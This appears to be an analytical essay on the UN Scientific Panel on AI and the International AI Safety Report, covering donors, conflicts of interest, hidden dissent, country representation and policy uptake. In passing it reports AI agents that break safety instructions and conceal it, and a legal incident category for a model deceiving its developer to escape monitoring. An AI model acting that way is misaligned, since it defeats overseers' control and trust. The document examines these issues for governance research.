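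Tucker and colleagues are right that the wording matters. A minister may fund research after reading about a disobedient agent, but call a regulator after reading about a negligent company. But the Panel anticipated part of the complaint by noting in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour, and that this behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The Panel's reason for alarm also applies under either wording. If current training methods produce agents that break safety instructions and hide it, suing one company for poor security will not correct the methods. Tucker and colleagues have identified a difference of emphasis between experts, which could be due to industry pressure or honest disagreement.

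Companies' influence through the evidence the panel uses is easier to document than their influence through its members. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, gives an example of the reliance on developers that Tucker and colleagues criticised. It traces the claims about Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in the report's box on dangerous cyber capabilities to three sources, all of which appear in the report's reference list. Two are Anthropic's own web pages, and the third is a blog post from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and had used the model as a partner in Anthropic's programme.

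The blogger calls this a closed circle of interested parties, which is a fair description of Anthropic's pages but a little harsh on Mozilla's. Mozilla had a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, but it also maintains the Firefox code and could check whether the flaws were real. A line in the box giving the source of each claim would have let readers make that distinction themselves.

Tucker and colleagues also count the Panel's figure for how fast AI is taking on longer tasks as evidence from developers or those close to them. That description is loose, because the figure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems but does not sell them. METR does need developers' cooperation to test the newest systems. But if the Panel treated METR's measurements as no more reliable than a company's launch announcement, it would have very little to say about recent systems.

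The Panel also depends on the International AI Safety Report, though this has had less attention. Ressa told the Assembly that the report had been an important source and that the Panel had "relied upon" its synthesis of impacts and risks. The Panel's preliminary report cites it for the evidence dilemma, among other points. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel. On some questions, the Panel has partly repeated an assessment over which he had the final say, so a government may mistake agreement between the two bodies for independent confirmation.

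### Four donors and no amounts

The UN's regular budget was evidently not enough to support the Panel's work. In the preliminary report, the secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, without whom the Panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities".

Tucker and colleagues note that the acknowledgement gives no amounts, does not separate money from contributions in kind, and mentions no conditions. A reader can't tell, for example, whether Spain's contribution included the Madrid meeting. They also find it awkward that three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth support a body that warns about the concentration of AI in rich countries and firms.

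Members are unpaid, so donors cannot reward them through the Panel, but donors can decide whether it meets in person and how many staff it has. In June, Bengio called further retreats "vital" and asked the governments present to keep paying for them. A donor who disliked a report could decline to fund the next retreat without giving a reason, and because the Panel has only four donors, losing one would probably hurt it.

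The government donors have milder interests than a large AI company would, since American and Chinese firms develop almost all the leading models, but they are not disinterested. Yutaka Matsuo, the Japanese member, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. His tie to a donor government is public, and no one has alleged that Japan used it to influence the Panel. But the Panel's website describes all members as independent of their governments, and a reader would have to compare the lists of members and donors to notice the connection.

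The Omidyar Network Fund has drawn more suspicion. Ahmed's allegation about the Panel's ties to donors appeared in the Byline Times on 25 September, four days after the Panel published its brief on OpenAI. The headline referred to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

The report documents that the fund supported the Panel. Ahmed alleges that Panel donors also financed the companies. If this is correct, the Panel has a conflict of interest, meaning a reason to be partial, even if everyone behaved well. Acknowledging the conflict would not mean admitting that a donor changed a finding, and the headline does not claim that any donor did.

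The Panel's published work shows little sign that donors softened it. Its members criticised OpenAI's security and warned in July that concentrating AI in a few firms could undermine democratic accountability. Donors could more plausibly have influenced what the Panel chose not to study, but that can't be determined from its publications.

Some recipients of the fund's money still publish criticism. Tech Policy Press, which published both critiques by Tucker and colleagues, has also received grants from the Omidyar Network. It discloses this in an editor's note below the July article.

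### Where did the disagreement go?

The most serious charge in the July critique is that the report smooths over disagreement among the Panel's members. Tucker and colleagues argue that 40 experts from different fields and regions were bound to disagree, and that the report should have shown this. The Panel's task includes documenting where scientists disagree, but in the disclaimer the members offer "a broad consensus", add that no member is expected to endorse every point, and affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (they presumably meant "unanimous").

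Dignum, one of the critics, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so she was not opposed to the idea. She and her co-authors wanted the Panel to explain how it weighs evidence, what counts as consensus and how it treats minority views. They also asked for public declarations of interests, a standing committee with rules on when members must withdraw, and pooled funding that no single government could tie to a particular result.

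The charge is only partly fair, because the report does describe disputes in the wider field. For instance, it explains that forecasts of AI's effect on productivity diverge because economists make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt it. It also says that experts disagree about whether recent election cases were AI-enabled interference. The September brief notes that some experts find human extinction plausible and others dismiss it.

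The report does not show readers where the members disagreed. Ressa promised the Assembly that "dissent stays visible", but it appears to have been visible only inside the Panel. She also described moments of "hair-tearing frustration", yet no member recorded an objection in the report. This suggests that the members either resolved every dispute or let some of them go.

Both probably happened. The rule agreed in Madrid allowed a dissenter to add a statement at the end of the report, which is a drastic step for someone who objects to one paragraph and must work with the same colleagues for another two and a half years. A member with a narrow objection had no obvious way to record it beside the relevant sentence. Seoighe had an easier choice when he recorded his two notes on the Safety Report, because he was an adviser commenting on other people's work.

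The lack of visible disagreement also makes it harder to judge the Panel's priorities. Tucker and colleagues say the report puts advanced AI and catastrophic risk first and covers the harms of existing systems less thoroughly, and so mirrors the research interests of the Panel's most prominent members. A second article, *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* in Tech Policy Press, argues that the report's definition of AI reflects Bengio's concern with existential risk.

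The panel's report covers a range of subjects, and only one of the panel's seven working groups dealt with the science of AI and its trajectory. The members wrote a good deal about children's safety, sexual deepfakes and neglected languages, including a case in which software translated "intravenous antibiotics" into Tigrinya as "intravenous insecticides". Ressa said that members from developing countries had pressed for more attention to opportunities.

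The "central warning" on the Panel's own *Preliminary Report* page is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, and its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, covered the subject most closely associated with Bengio. He also co-leads LawZero, a non-profit that works on making AI safe, so he has a professional stake in how seriously governments take the risk. The evidence may fully justify the emphasis, especially after the events of the summer. However, the members have described their themes as the most pressing for policy without explaining how they ranked them. In October, Tucker and colleagues still listed the Panel's "structural opacity" among their objections.

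## Does narrow country representation weaken trust?

An assessment can be free of interference and still lack experts from most of the countries whose governments are supposed to use it. Experience with environmental assessments suggests that such narrow representation weakens trust. But that evidence comes mainly from case studies, which are much better at showing that distrust exists than at identifying its causes.

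Missing countries could matter in four ways:

- The authors overlook local evidence, so the assessment is less accurate whether or not anyone notices.
- The agenda follows the concerns of the countries that took part. The findings may be correct but answer questions that other governments aren't asking.
- Outsiders suspect bias, which they can do even when the findings are right and the topics well chosen.
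- Nobody at home can explain or defend the findings. A minister who receives a long report from abroad may have no trusted scientist to ask about it.

Of these problems, only the suspicion of bias is itself a form of distrust, but the others can lead to it. For example, a government that finds an error about its own country has reason to doubt the other chapters. The remedies also differ, since giving a country's diplomat a seat might reduce suspicion without adding any local evidence. Better local data could correct the report, but it might not reassure anyone who suspects bias.

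### A quarrel over emissions accounts

The World Resources Institute (WRI), a think tank in Washington, concluded in its *World Resources* report for 1990–91 that developing countries caused nearly half of the global warming problem. This surprised many readers, who thought the main cause was the North's heavy use of fossil fuels. In 1991 Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi replied with *Global Warming in an Unequal World: A Case of Environmental Colonialism*. *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, an article in *Down To Earth*, a magazine linked to the Centre, explains their main objection.

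Oceans and forests absorb part of the greenhouse gases that people emit. To calculate how much each country adds to the atmosphere, an analyst must decide how to divide this absorption among countries. WRI divided it in proportion to emissions, so the biggest polluters received the most credit. Agarwal and Narain divided it by population.

Suppose a rich country with 100 million people emits 80 units of gas, a poor country with 900 million people emits 20, and the sinks absorb 50. Under WRI's method, the rich country gets a credit of 40 and the poor country a credit of 10. Their net emissions are then 40 and 10, so the poor country is responsible for 20% of the total. If the credit is divided by population instead, the rich country gets 5 and the poor country 45. The rich country then has net emissions of 75, while the poor country has none and 25 units of unused credit.

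Both calculations use the same measurements. They differ on who has a claim to the sinks, a question of fairness that WRI had answered within a table of emissions. Other Indian researchers also challenged the figures, including Pachauri, Gupta and Mehra (1992) in *A reappraisal of WRI's estimates of greenhouse gas emissions*. R. K. Pachauri became chair of the IPCC in 2002.

A related dispute concerned how much methane India's rice fields emit. American estimates, based on measurements from other countries, had put the figure at about 38 million tonnes a year. When Indian scientists measured the fields themselves in 1991, they estimated about 4 million. Kandlikar and Sagar (1997), in *Climate Change Science and Policy*, discuss this measurement effort, the Indian Methane Campaign, as an example of coordinated research in the country.

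The methane figures are good evidence that assessors can miss something important when a country's scientists are absent. The argument over sinks fits the second and third mechanisms better, because critics in Delhi saw self-interest in a choice that seemed natural to WRI's staff in Washington. Neither episode proves that an Indian co-author would have changed WRI's method. WRI was also an American institute rather than an intergovernmental body. Its critics had their own interest in the result, since lower figures for India would weaken the case for restricting India's emissions.

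### How India received global assessments

In *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?* (1999), the political scientist Frank Biermann found that global assessments had a limited effect on policy in India. His reasons included a shortage of Southern experts in the assessment bodies, the low priority of global environmental problems in Indian politics, and a lack of independent Indian research on those problems.

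These reasons correspond to different mechanisms. The shortage of Southern experts could lead to missing evidence or to suspicion. The subject's low priority is an agenda problem, and it would have limited the influence of even an all-Indian panel. Weak research capacity at home leaves few people to check a global finding and explain it to a ministry. Biermann studied one country where all these conditions held at once, so his work can't show how much each contributed. He did not treat participation as a complete remedy, and also recommended building up research in the South and paying more attention to developing countries' social and economic circumstances.

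In *Science as Power in International Environmental Negotiations* (2000), Biermann then looked for actual bias in global assessments. He judged that many of their components favoured neither North nor South, but he also found cases in which assessors had disadvantaged the South by leaving out information, framing a problem in a particular way or choosing one method over another. He argued that even a few such cases mattered because they fed a general belief in the South that "international science" could not be taken at face value. His account explains how missing evidence and a skewed agenda can lead to distrust of sound findings.

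Some Indian critics expressed that distrust openly. The Centre for Science and Environment's *Deep Impact shallow response*, from the early 2000s, counts eight Indian scientists and 227 Americans at the IPCC. It cites a scientist named Sinha, who thought political considerations coloured almost all the science the IPCC advocated. He concluded that more scientists from India and other developing countries should take part, not that India should ignore the IPCC. His remarks are evidence that suspicion and exclusion went together, but the organisation that published them had attacked WRI's figures a decade earlier, so they may not represent Indian scientists in general.

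Similar suspicion had already shaped climate diplomacy. Pearce and Mahony (2023) describe how developing countries feared that the West would dominate climate science, and how treaty negotiations moved away from the IPCC to a separate UN body in 1990. Governments adopted the climate convention two years later, so they had not rejected the science, but they had made sure that a group of mostly Western experts would not also run the talks.

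### Narrow assessments that people used

Biermann's study of India also became a chapter in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), edited by Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson, which compares cases in which assessments had much or little influence. In the introduction, *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) add to the earlier framework of credibility, legitimacy and salience the point that the same assessment can be legitimate in one country and suspect in another. From most of the book's cases, they also conclude that influence depends on involving an assessment's users and building their capacity to contribute to it and understand it.

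Those conclusions support wider participation, but some of the cases complicate them. Noelle Eckley Selin examined regionally focused assessments made under a European and North American agreement on air pollution. These assessments significantly influenced global negotiations over persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that break down very slowly. Evidently, countries outside the two regions could negotiate on the basis of an assessment they had not taken part in.

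Stacy VanDeveer studied Central and Eastern European states, where assessments of acid rain became more influential over time. VanDeveer attributes this mainly to changes in the wider political context rather than in the assessments. An assessment's influence can therefore change for reasons that have little to do with who wrote it.

The UN's committee on atomic radiation also counts against the view that trust requires broad membership. Only 31 states can take part, and Velasco and colleagues say perspectives from the Global North dominated its early work, yet they credit it with keeping its scientific authority for nearly seven decades. They don't measure how much the excluded states trust it, so its reputation may be strongest among the countries that belong to it or run large nuclear industries.

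Two other chapters suggest that what happens inside a country can matter more than whether it is represented among an assessment's authors. Liliana Andonova compared how Poland and Bulgaria responded to assessments commissioned by the European Union and the World Bank. She attributed the difference to how assessors had worked in each country, from data collection to the final report. Anthony Patt asked why only some farmers in Zimbabwe used rainfall forecasts based on global assessments of El Niño. In later research with Pablo Suarez and Chiedza Gwata, he found that farmers who had attended a short workshop were more likely to use the forecasts than those who had heard them in other ways.

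This is some of the better evidence for the fourth mechanism, having no one at home to explain the findings. It also suggests an easier remedy than a seat on the panel, because the farmers had no part in writing the forecast and needed someone to answer their questions about it. But a finance ministry deciding whether to believe a report on AI is a very different audience and may care more about who wrote it.

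Clark and his co-editors wanted to "articulate and explore propositions" that later researchers could test. They chose cases to widen their knowledge of assessments, not to form a representative sample, so the book can show that narrow membership sometimes accompanies weak influence and sometimes doesn't, but not how often.

### What the authorship figures can prove

Researchers have counted IPCC authors in much more detail than they have studied readers' trust. *Who Participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and Why* (Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar, 2011) examined 4,394 author places in the four assessments from 1990 to 2007. Europeans and North Americans held more than 75% of them. About 45% of countries had never supplied an author, and none of those countries was on the climate convention's list of industrialised countries.

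The researchers then used a regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, and found that income per person, population, higher education and use of English were each associated with a country having more authors. Among countries not on the industrialised list, English-speaking countries participated 2.5 times as much as the others. African countries had more authors than their population and economic data would predict, while Asian and South American countries had fewer. The small island states of Oceania were the most under-represented.

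These results help explain why countries are missing, but the study measured authorship, not trust, so it doesn't show what governments think about their countries' absence.

Esteve Corbera and colleagues used the CVs of the scientists who assessed mitigation in the IPCC's fifth report to trace where they had trained and with whom they had published (*Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, 2016). Institutions in the United States and the UK dominated the scientists' training, although the scientists formally represented a more diverse set of countries. In *Who writes international climate change reports?*, Corbera writes that the shortage of scholars trained in the South may reflect a structural problem that the IPCC cannot solve.

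A Stanford degree doesn't make a Kenyan economist think like an American, and Corbera's data can't show that it does. But the data do weaken the assumption that a wider range of nationalities brings an equally wide range of methods and questions.

IPCC authorship has become much more balanced. Carbon Brief's *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* reports that fewer than 20% of authors on the 1990 assessment came from institutions in the Global South. For the seventh assessment, the IPCC chose more than 660 scientists from 90 countries. Carbon Brief (2025) found that 42% of them work at institutions in the Global South and 50% are citizens of countries there. Progress between those two assessments was slower. In the recent reports examined by the Carnegie Endowment (2023), 42% of authors came from Europe and less than a third from Africa, Asia and Latin America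 combined.

The deadlock over the seventh assessment suggests that representation doesn't strongly determine trust. If it did, relations between the IPCC and developing countries should have become easier as these shares rose. India supplied 14 authors to the 2022 mitigation report, one of the largest national contingents, yet it is among the countries asking for later publication. Small island states, which have supplied very few authors, want the reports sooner.

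This comparison is only suggestive. A government can ask for more time without distrusting the science, and small island states have an urgent interest in strong findings about sea-level rise. The stakes of climate policy have also grown since 1990, which could have cancelled out any gain in trust from better representation. Still, it suggests that a government's interests affect its attitude to an assessment at least as much as the authors' nationality does.

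A more direct test would give officials in several countries the same finding, randomly vary the nationalities of its supposed authors, and ask how much the officials believed it. None of these studies did that. Crippa and Bayer's experiment tested authors' decisions, not readers' trust. The evidence for a link between representation and trust therefore consists of critics' own statements, case studies with several possible causes, and correlations.

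### Counting the AI bodies

International AI bodies had limited membership before the Safety Report. The Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France proposed in 2018, carried out research meant to connect theory with practice. By 2024 it had 28 member countries and the EU, as Pouget and colleagues note. Senegal was the only African member, and China did not belong. The partnership merged with the OECD's work on AI that year, bringing the combined membership to 44 countries. It is unclear whether narrow membership limited the partnership's influence, because the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 led governments to set up new processes before it had much chance to prove itself.

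Pouget and colleagues say the Safety Report was also not fully inclusive because it involved only a few dozen countries, "largely high-income". The panel that advises Bengio and colleagues had places for 30 countries in July 2025, although Australia and the Philippines had not yet named anyone. The American departure left 29, or 15% of the UN's 193 members. The EU's own nominee indirectly represents another 21 European states. No Caribbean, Central Asian or Pacific island state has a nominee.

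More than half of the world's people live in the 29 countries represented in the Safety Report, which include China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. The report therefore represents a much larger share of the world's population than of its countries. Small and poor countries are the most likely to be missing, and they also have the fewest experts of their own to check the report's findings.

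The UN Panel has members from 37 countries. IISD, a Canadian think tank, said the list reflected geographical representation. The table compares both bodies with the UN's five regional groups, using the member profiles of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and approximate populations for 2025:

| UN regional group | Share of UN states | Share of world population | Countries with a Safety Report nominee | UN Panel seats by nationality | UN Panel seats by place of work |
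|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 28% (54) | 19% | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Asia-Pacific | 28% (54) | 57% | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Eastern Europe | 12% (23) | 4% | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 17% (33) | 8% | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 15% (29) | 12% | 13 | 15 | 22 |
| Unclear | – | – | – | – | 2 |
| Total | 193 | 100% | 29 | 40 | 40 |

The Western group includes Australia, Canada, Israel, New Zealand and Türkiye, and the UN counts the United States as a member for elections. The Asia-Pacific group includes Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states, so the groups don't divide neatly into rich and poor.

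By nationality, the Western group has 15 of the Panel's seats, or 37.5%. That is two and a half times its share of states and about three times its share of population. If seats were proportional to the number of states, it would have six, while Africa and the Asia-Pacific would have 11 each. Africa's eight seats closely match its share of population. The Asia-Pacific falls furthest short of its population share, which would give it 23 seats. This is partly because the Panel allows at most two members per nationality, so China and India can hold only four seats between them despite having more than a third of the world's people.

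The UN Panel draws on only slightly more countries than the Safety Report. Thirteen Western and nine Asia-Pacific countries have a national on the UN Panel, and the same numbers have a nominee on the Safety Report's panel. The largest difference is in Africa, with eight countries represented on the UN Panel and three on the Safety Report's. The UN Panel's main advantage in political legitimacy must therefore be that anyone could apply and all 193 states could vote on the result.

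### Passports and workplaces

Sorting members by where they work shifts the balance further towards the West. Seven members from outside the Western group have their main posts in Western countries: four Africans, an Iranian, a Latvian and a national of Saint Kitts and Nevis. No member from the Western group clearly works mainly outside it. The profiles of Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde and Bilal Mateen of Pakistan don't make clear where they are based. Maria Ressa counts here as working in the Philippines, where she co-founded the news site Rappler, though she is also a professor at Columbia University in New York.

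Only three of the Panel's eight African members clearly work in Africa, and one runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. At least seven of the 40 members hold or held their main post in the United States, although only two are American. The Panel's rules permit this because they limit how many members can share a nationality or employer, but not how many can work in the same country. Princeton, for example, employs one member from Senegal and another from Latvia.

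The IPCC has a similar but smaller gap. Global South representation in its seventh assessment is eight percentage points lower when Carbon Brief counts by institution instead of citizenship. On the UN Panel, the same change lowers the combined share of the African, Asia-Pacific and Latin American groups from 55% to between 35% and 40%, depending on where two members with unclear affiliations work. The two results are only roughly comparable because the categories differ and one person is 2.5% of a 40-member panel.

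Whether nationality or place of work matters more depends on how representation affects trust. People judging whether a panel looks biased will probably notice nationality first, because the UN publishes it beside each member's name. Place of work is a better guide to professional incentives, which is why Crippa and Bayer defined an author's national ties by country of employment. An Ethiopian or Senegalese member who works abroad may have less reason to please the government at home, which helps independence, but may also have fewer contacts in its ministries.

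Neither count is a reliable guide to local evidence. Vukosi Marivate works in Pretoria and co-founded Masakhane, a research network for African languages. Leslie Teo, in Singapore, leads development of a language model for South-East Asia. Both bring knowledge that a general AI expert from the same country might lack. Tegawendé Bissyandé is a professor in Luxembourg and also co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. Counting him only as a European academic overlooks a connection that could help with evidence and explanation.

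The Safety Report may be better placed than the UN Panel to have its findings explained to governments, even though it involves fewer countries. Kenya's nominee in 2025 was a deputy director in its ICT ministry, and Nigeria's was an adviser to the minister responsible for communications and the digital economy. People in these positions can take findings directly to the officials who need them, and the report's advisers have a duty to promote it in their own countries. The UN Panel's members are more independent of their governments but have no comparable duty.

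The appointment vote in February is a weak test of whether countries support only panels that include one of their nationals. The list won 117 votes, and at most 36 of those came from countries with a member on it, since the United States voted against. At least 81 governments therefore supported a list that included none of their nationals. Solidarity among developing countries may explain many of those votes, and appointing a panel is easier than accepting an unwelcome finding. But most of the governments that voted for the list evidently did not treat a national seat as a condition of support.

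### Seats without influence, and breadth with a price

Having a seat doesn't guarantee influence over a report. Adding 20 more countries to the Safety Report's panel would give those governments information and a chance to object, but no control over the text. Some governments have influence without a seat. In Crippa and Bayer's data, Saint Lucia got an unusually high share of its comments into the IPCC's 2022 mitigation summary, although it had few or no authors working on the relevant chapters. A small ministry may gain more by sending precise comments than by securing an author and sending none.

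National seats can also leave out people within a country. The IIED (2026) interviewed nine IPCC and IPBES authors with experience of Indigenous knowledge and concluded that meaningful engagement with it "remains elusive". It recommends involving Indigenous peoples from the scoping stage, before others have decided which questions to ask. The sample was small, and none of the interviewees spoke as an ordinary reader of the reports, but their point also applies to AI. A software engineer from a capital city may know little about how an automated welfare system treats people who speak a minority language.

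Breadth may also reduce expertise and speed. Pouget and colleagues argue that greater inclusion reduces both speed and clarity of purpose, and that a wider scope gives governments more to fight over. China and France also want to develop their own AI industries and may be as frustrated as low-income countries by a report devoted to the risks of advanced AI, so Pouget and colleagues do not see this simply as a conflict between rich and poor countries.

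The UN Panel's experience suggests that the delay caused by broader representation depends on who is included. Experts from 37 countries produced a preliminary report in four months, though with little time for outside review. Most of the IPCC's delays come from negotiations between governments, not from the variety of its authors. The loss of expertise is harder to judge. The UN had 2,600 applicants for 40 places, so it could probably have found more qualified people in under-represented regions for most subjects. It would have had more difficulty finding people there who had trained the largest models, because few people outside the United States and China have done so.

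Adding a country can even reduce support for a panel, as Ukraine's abstention showed. Leaving Russia out might have won Ukraine's support, but it would have let Russia make the same complaint that Indian scientists once made about the IPCC. The Panel also has members from both Iran and Israel, and almost any list that broad will include someone whom some government can't accept.

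## Have governments used the AI assessments?

Governments have welcomed both AI assessments, but there is little evidence that either has changed what governments do. The best evidence is anonymous workshop remarks linking the Safety Report to rules in California and China. No known law or national policy is based on the UN Panel's findings, although developing countries have cited them when asking for money and training.

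An outsider can observe four kinds of use, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Kind of use | What it looks like | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | A government names the report | Yes, for example the UK | Yes, the EU and many others |
| Reason | A government cites a finding to support its position | Probably, in California | Yes, the Group of 77 |
| Change | A government writes or alters a rule because of the report | Possibly, in California and China | No known case |
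| Common ground | Governments on opposite sides of a negotiation accept a finding as settled | No known case | No known case |

A government gives up almost nothing by mentioning a report, and a transcript is enough to prove that it did. To prove that a report changed a rule, a researcher would need to know what the rule would have been without it. Reports become common ground among governments even less often, though the IPCC's approved summaries usually have that status in the UN climate talks.

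Counting citations can also understate use, because officials may read a report and adjust their advice without naming it. Governments sometimes fail to mention even their own work. In May 2026 the G7 countries updated the Hiroshima AI Process, their scheme under which companies report how they manage AI risks. A month later their leaders met in Évian, France, and adopted nine declarations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders' texts did not refer to the process. A government's silence about an outside report is therefore weak evidence that it distrusts the report.

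### The Safety Report in California and China

The link to California and China comes from a meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI on 23 July 2026. The meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous, so readers cannot ask them for their evidence.

California passed a law known as SB 53 in September 2025. It requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report four kinds of serious incident to the state:

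- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without permission, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer in order to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe

Tanner and colleagues report that these provisions draw on the Safety Report and on California's expert report on frontier AI. They add that California and New York have coordinated on how to define an AI incident, so any influence may have spread beyond one state.

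The Safety Report covers loss of control and deception at length, so the claim is plausible. But many other publications do too, and California's experts had written their own assessment for the legislators. The Safety Report may have mattered mainly as a source for that assessment. Science often reaches laws through such intermediate reports, but this makes it hard to tell what the legislators would have written without the Safety Report.

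The evidence about China is thinner. Workshop participants said that the Safety Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and influence how people there track risks. The published summary does not name the law. If the participants are right, China has adopted the report's categories rather than a finding about how likely or serious the risks are.

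Categories can still have practical effects, since a regulator whose rules list malfunctions separately from misuse has a reason to collect cases in which nobody meant harm. But engineers used both terms long before the Safety Report, and Chinese officials could have arrived at a similar list on their own. The participants also disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of human-level AI, so sharing the categories has evidently not settled how much the risks matter.

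Both cases come from countries that had a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel at the time, although California had no seat of its own. No country without a nominee is known to have changed a rule because of the Safety Report, but such cases could easily have gone unnoticed. According to the UN transcript, Morocco's delegate told the General Assembly in June 2026 that more than 80 countries were creating their own AI rules. Only 29 countries have a nominee, so more than 50 of those writing rules must lack one.

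At the same session, the UK asked how the UN Panel would avoid duplicating the Safety Report. Its question is weak evidence of wider acceptance because the UK commissioned the report.

### How the UN Panel presented its findings in Geneva

The Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. More than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Delegates found copies of the UN Panel's preliminary report on their chairs. Bengio and Ressa introduced the report, and then one member from each of the seven working groups presented findings.

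Ressa described three cases to show what the risks meant for people. One was the faulty medical translation into Tigrinya. In another, an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The third concerned a boy of 14 who had talked to a chatbot for months before his death in 2024, without it ever suggesting that he call for help.

Bengio reminded delegates that the Panel made no policy recommendations. He then called the current path of AI development "seriously dangerous", making clear that this was his own opinion, and said that governments and the public needed to "wake up", according to UN Transcripts' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the session. A delegate who already doubted the Panel's neutrality could still have used either remark against it.

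Joëlle Barral presented the findings on science, health, education and farming. One of her examples was AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and that 3 million researchers now use. Barral works at Google DeepMind, which made AlphaFold, but she did not mention this in her talk. The example was a good one, but delegates who did not know where she worked could not take her interest into account.

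Guterres spoke before the Panel did and summarised its report as three warnings about the speed of AI, the concentration of power and the loss of shared truth. He then set out his own priorities, including a pledge on child safety and a global fund to give poorer countries skills, data and computing power. Some of his proposals could not have come from the report. He had launched an initiative on the environmental effects of AI two weeks earlier, before the report came out, and he called for a ban on autonomous weapons, which the Panel is not allowed to assess. Because he moved straight from the science to his proposals, listeners could easily have taken them for the Panel's own.

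### What governments said

The Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc, made the most use of the report. Uruguay, speaking for the Group, said the report "confirms, through scientific evidence" many concerns that developing countries had raised. The Group cited the findings that computing power, data and expertise are highly concentrated, and that AI may deepen inequality unless countries invest in infrastructure and skills. It used these findings to argue for permanent capacity-building, voluntary financing and technology transfer.

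The Group clearly used the finding as a reason for its position, but the finding did not change that position. The Group had already asked the Panel about financing and technology transfer in June, before it could have read the report. It also used the report selectively, omitting the Panel's central warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

The Group made this statement on behalf of China as well as its own members, including India. In June, China had hoped the Panel would make recommendations that were "practical, effective, and actionable", while India had warned it against "policy prescription". The Panel left recommendations out, as India wanted. The Group then made its own, which gave China some of what it had asked for.

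China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in May that it wanted to advance both the Panel and the Global Dialogue, so that AI would not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy". But China is also building its own organisation. Ten days after the Dialogue closed, it opened a conference in Shanghai where 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization. China can therefore support the UN Panel without relying on it.

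The EU praised the Panel but did not cite a specific finding. In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), its speaker, Roberto Viola of the European Commission, said the preliminary findings had "already made an important contribution to this Dialogue" but did not say what the contribution was. He spoke about harm to children and attacks on power grids without linking either to the report, and he called it critical that the Panel work free of external pressure.

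The EU may have had less use for the findings because it already has an AI law and came to Geneva partly to offer it as an example. That summer it postponed the law's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months. Viola did not connect that decision to any of the Panel's findings.

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who talked about adopting AI and economic growth. According to an attendee's notes, *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026), she also wanted industry as a full partner because companies often understand AI development better than governments do. Neither Richardson nor Tanner and colleagues record her mentioning the Panel, but both accounts are short, so she could have mentioned it in passing. The transcript of the General Assembly's June session with the Panel records no American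 speaker.

When Ressa launched the report on 1 July, she said that avoiding prescriptions made it "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" (UN Transcripts' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*). But the American objection predates the report. In July 2025, a month before the General Assembly founded the Panel, the administration's AI Action Plan opposed international bodies creating AI governance frameworks (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)). In February 2026, eight days after the vote on the Panel's members, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

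The US government probably wouldn't have responded to a differently worded report either. But its interest in "real-world harms" suggests that a narrow brief, for instance on child safety, would be more likely to get a response than a general report.

### What the co-chairs' summary kept

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue and wrote its summary. They listed four areas of "emerging convergence", which appear in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

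1. AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, since access alone is not enough.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
3. Everyone involved must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform".

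None of the four points mentions the Panel. The first two closely match its findings, and several of its members had told delegates that access to AI does not guarantee benefits. But governments had made capacity-building their top priority before they saw the report. They were the only group to rank it first in the consultations for the Dialogue, which drew over 1,500 written submissions. Most other groups put safety first. The co-chairs might well have written the same two points without the Panel.

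The Panel's central warning is missing from the co-chairs' list of what governments agreed on. Bengio had told the delegates that there were "no known technical guarantees" that AI would follow human instructions, norms or laws. The co-chairs may have left this out because governments disagreed about it, or because too few of them raised it. The warning stayed in the Panel's report because governments do not approve the Panel's findings, but that rule could not ensure that the warning appeared on the list.

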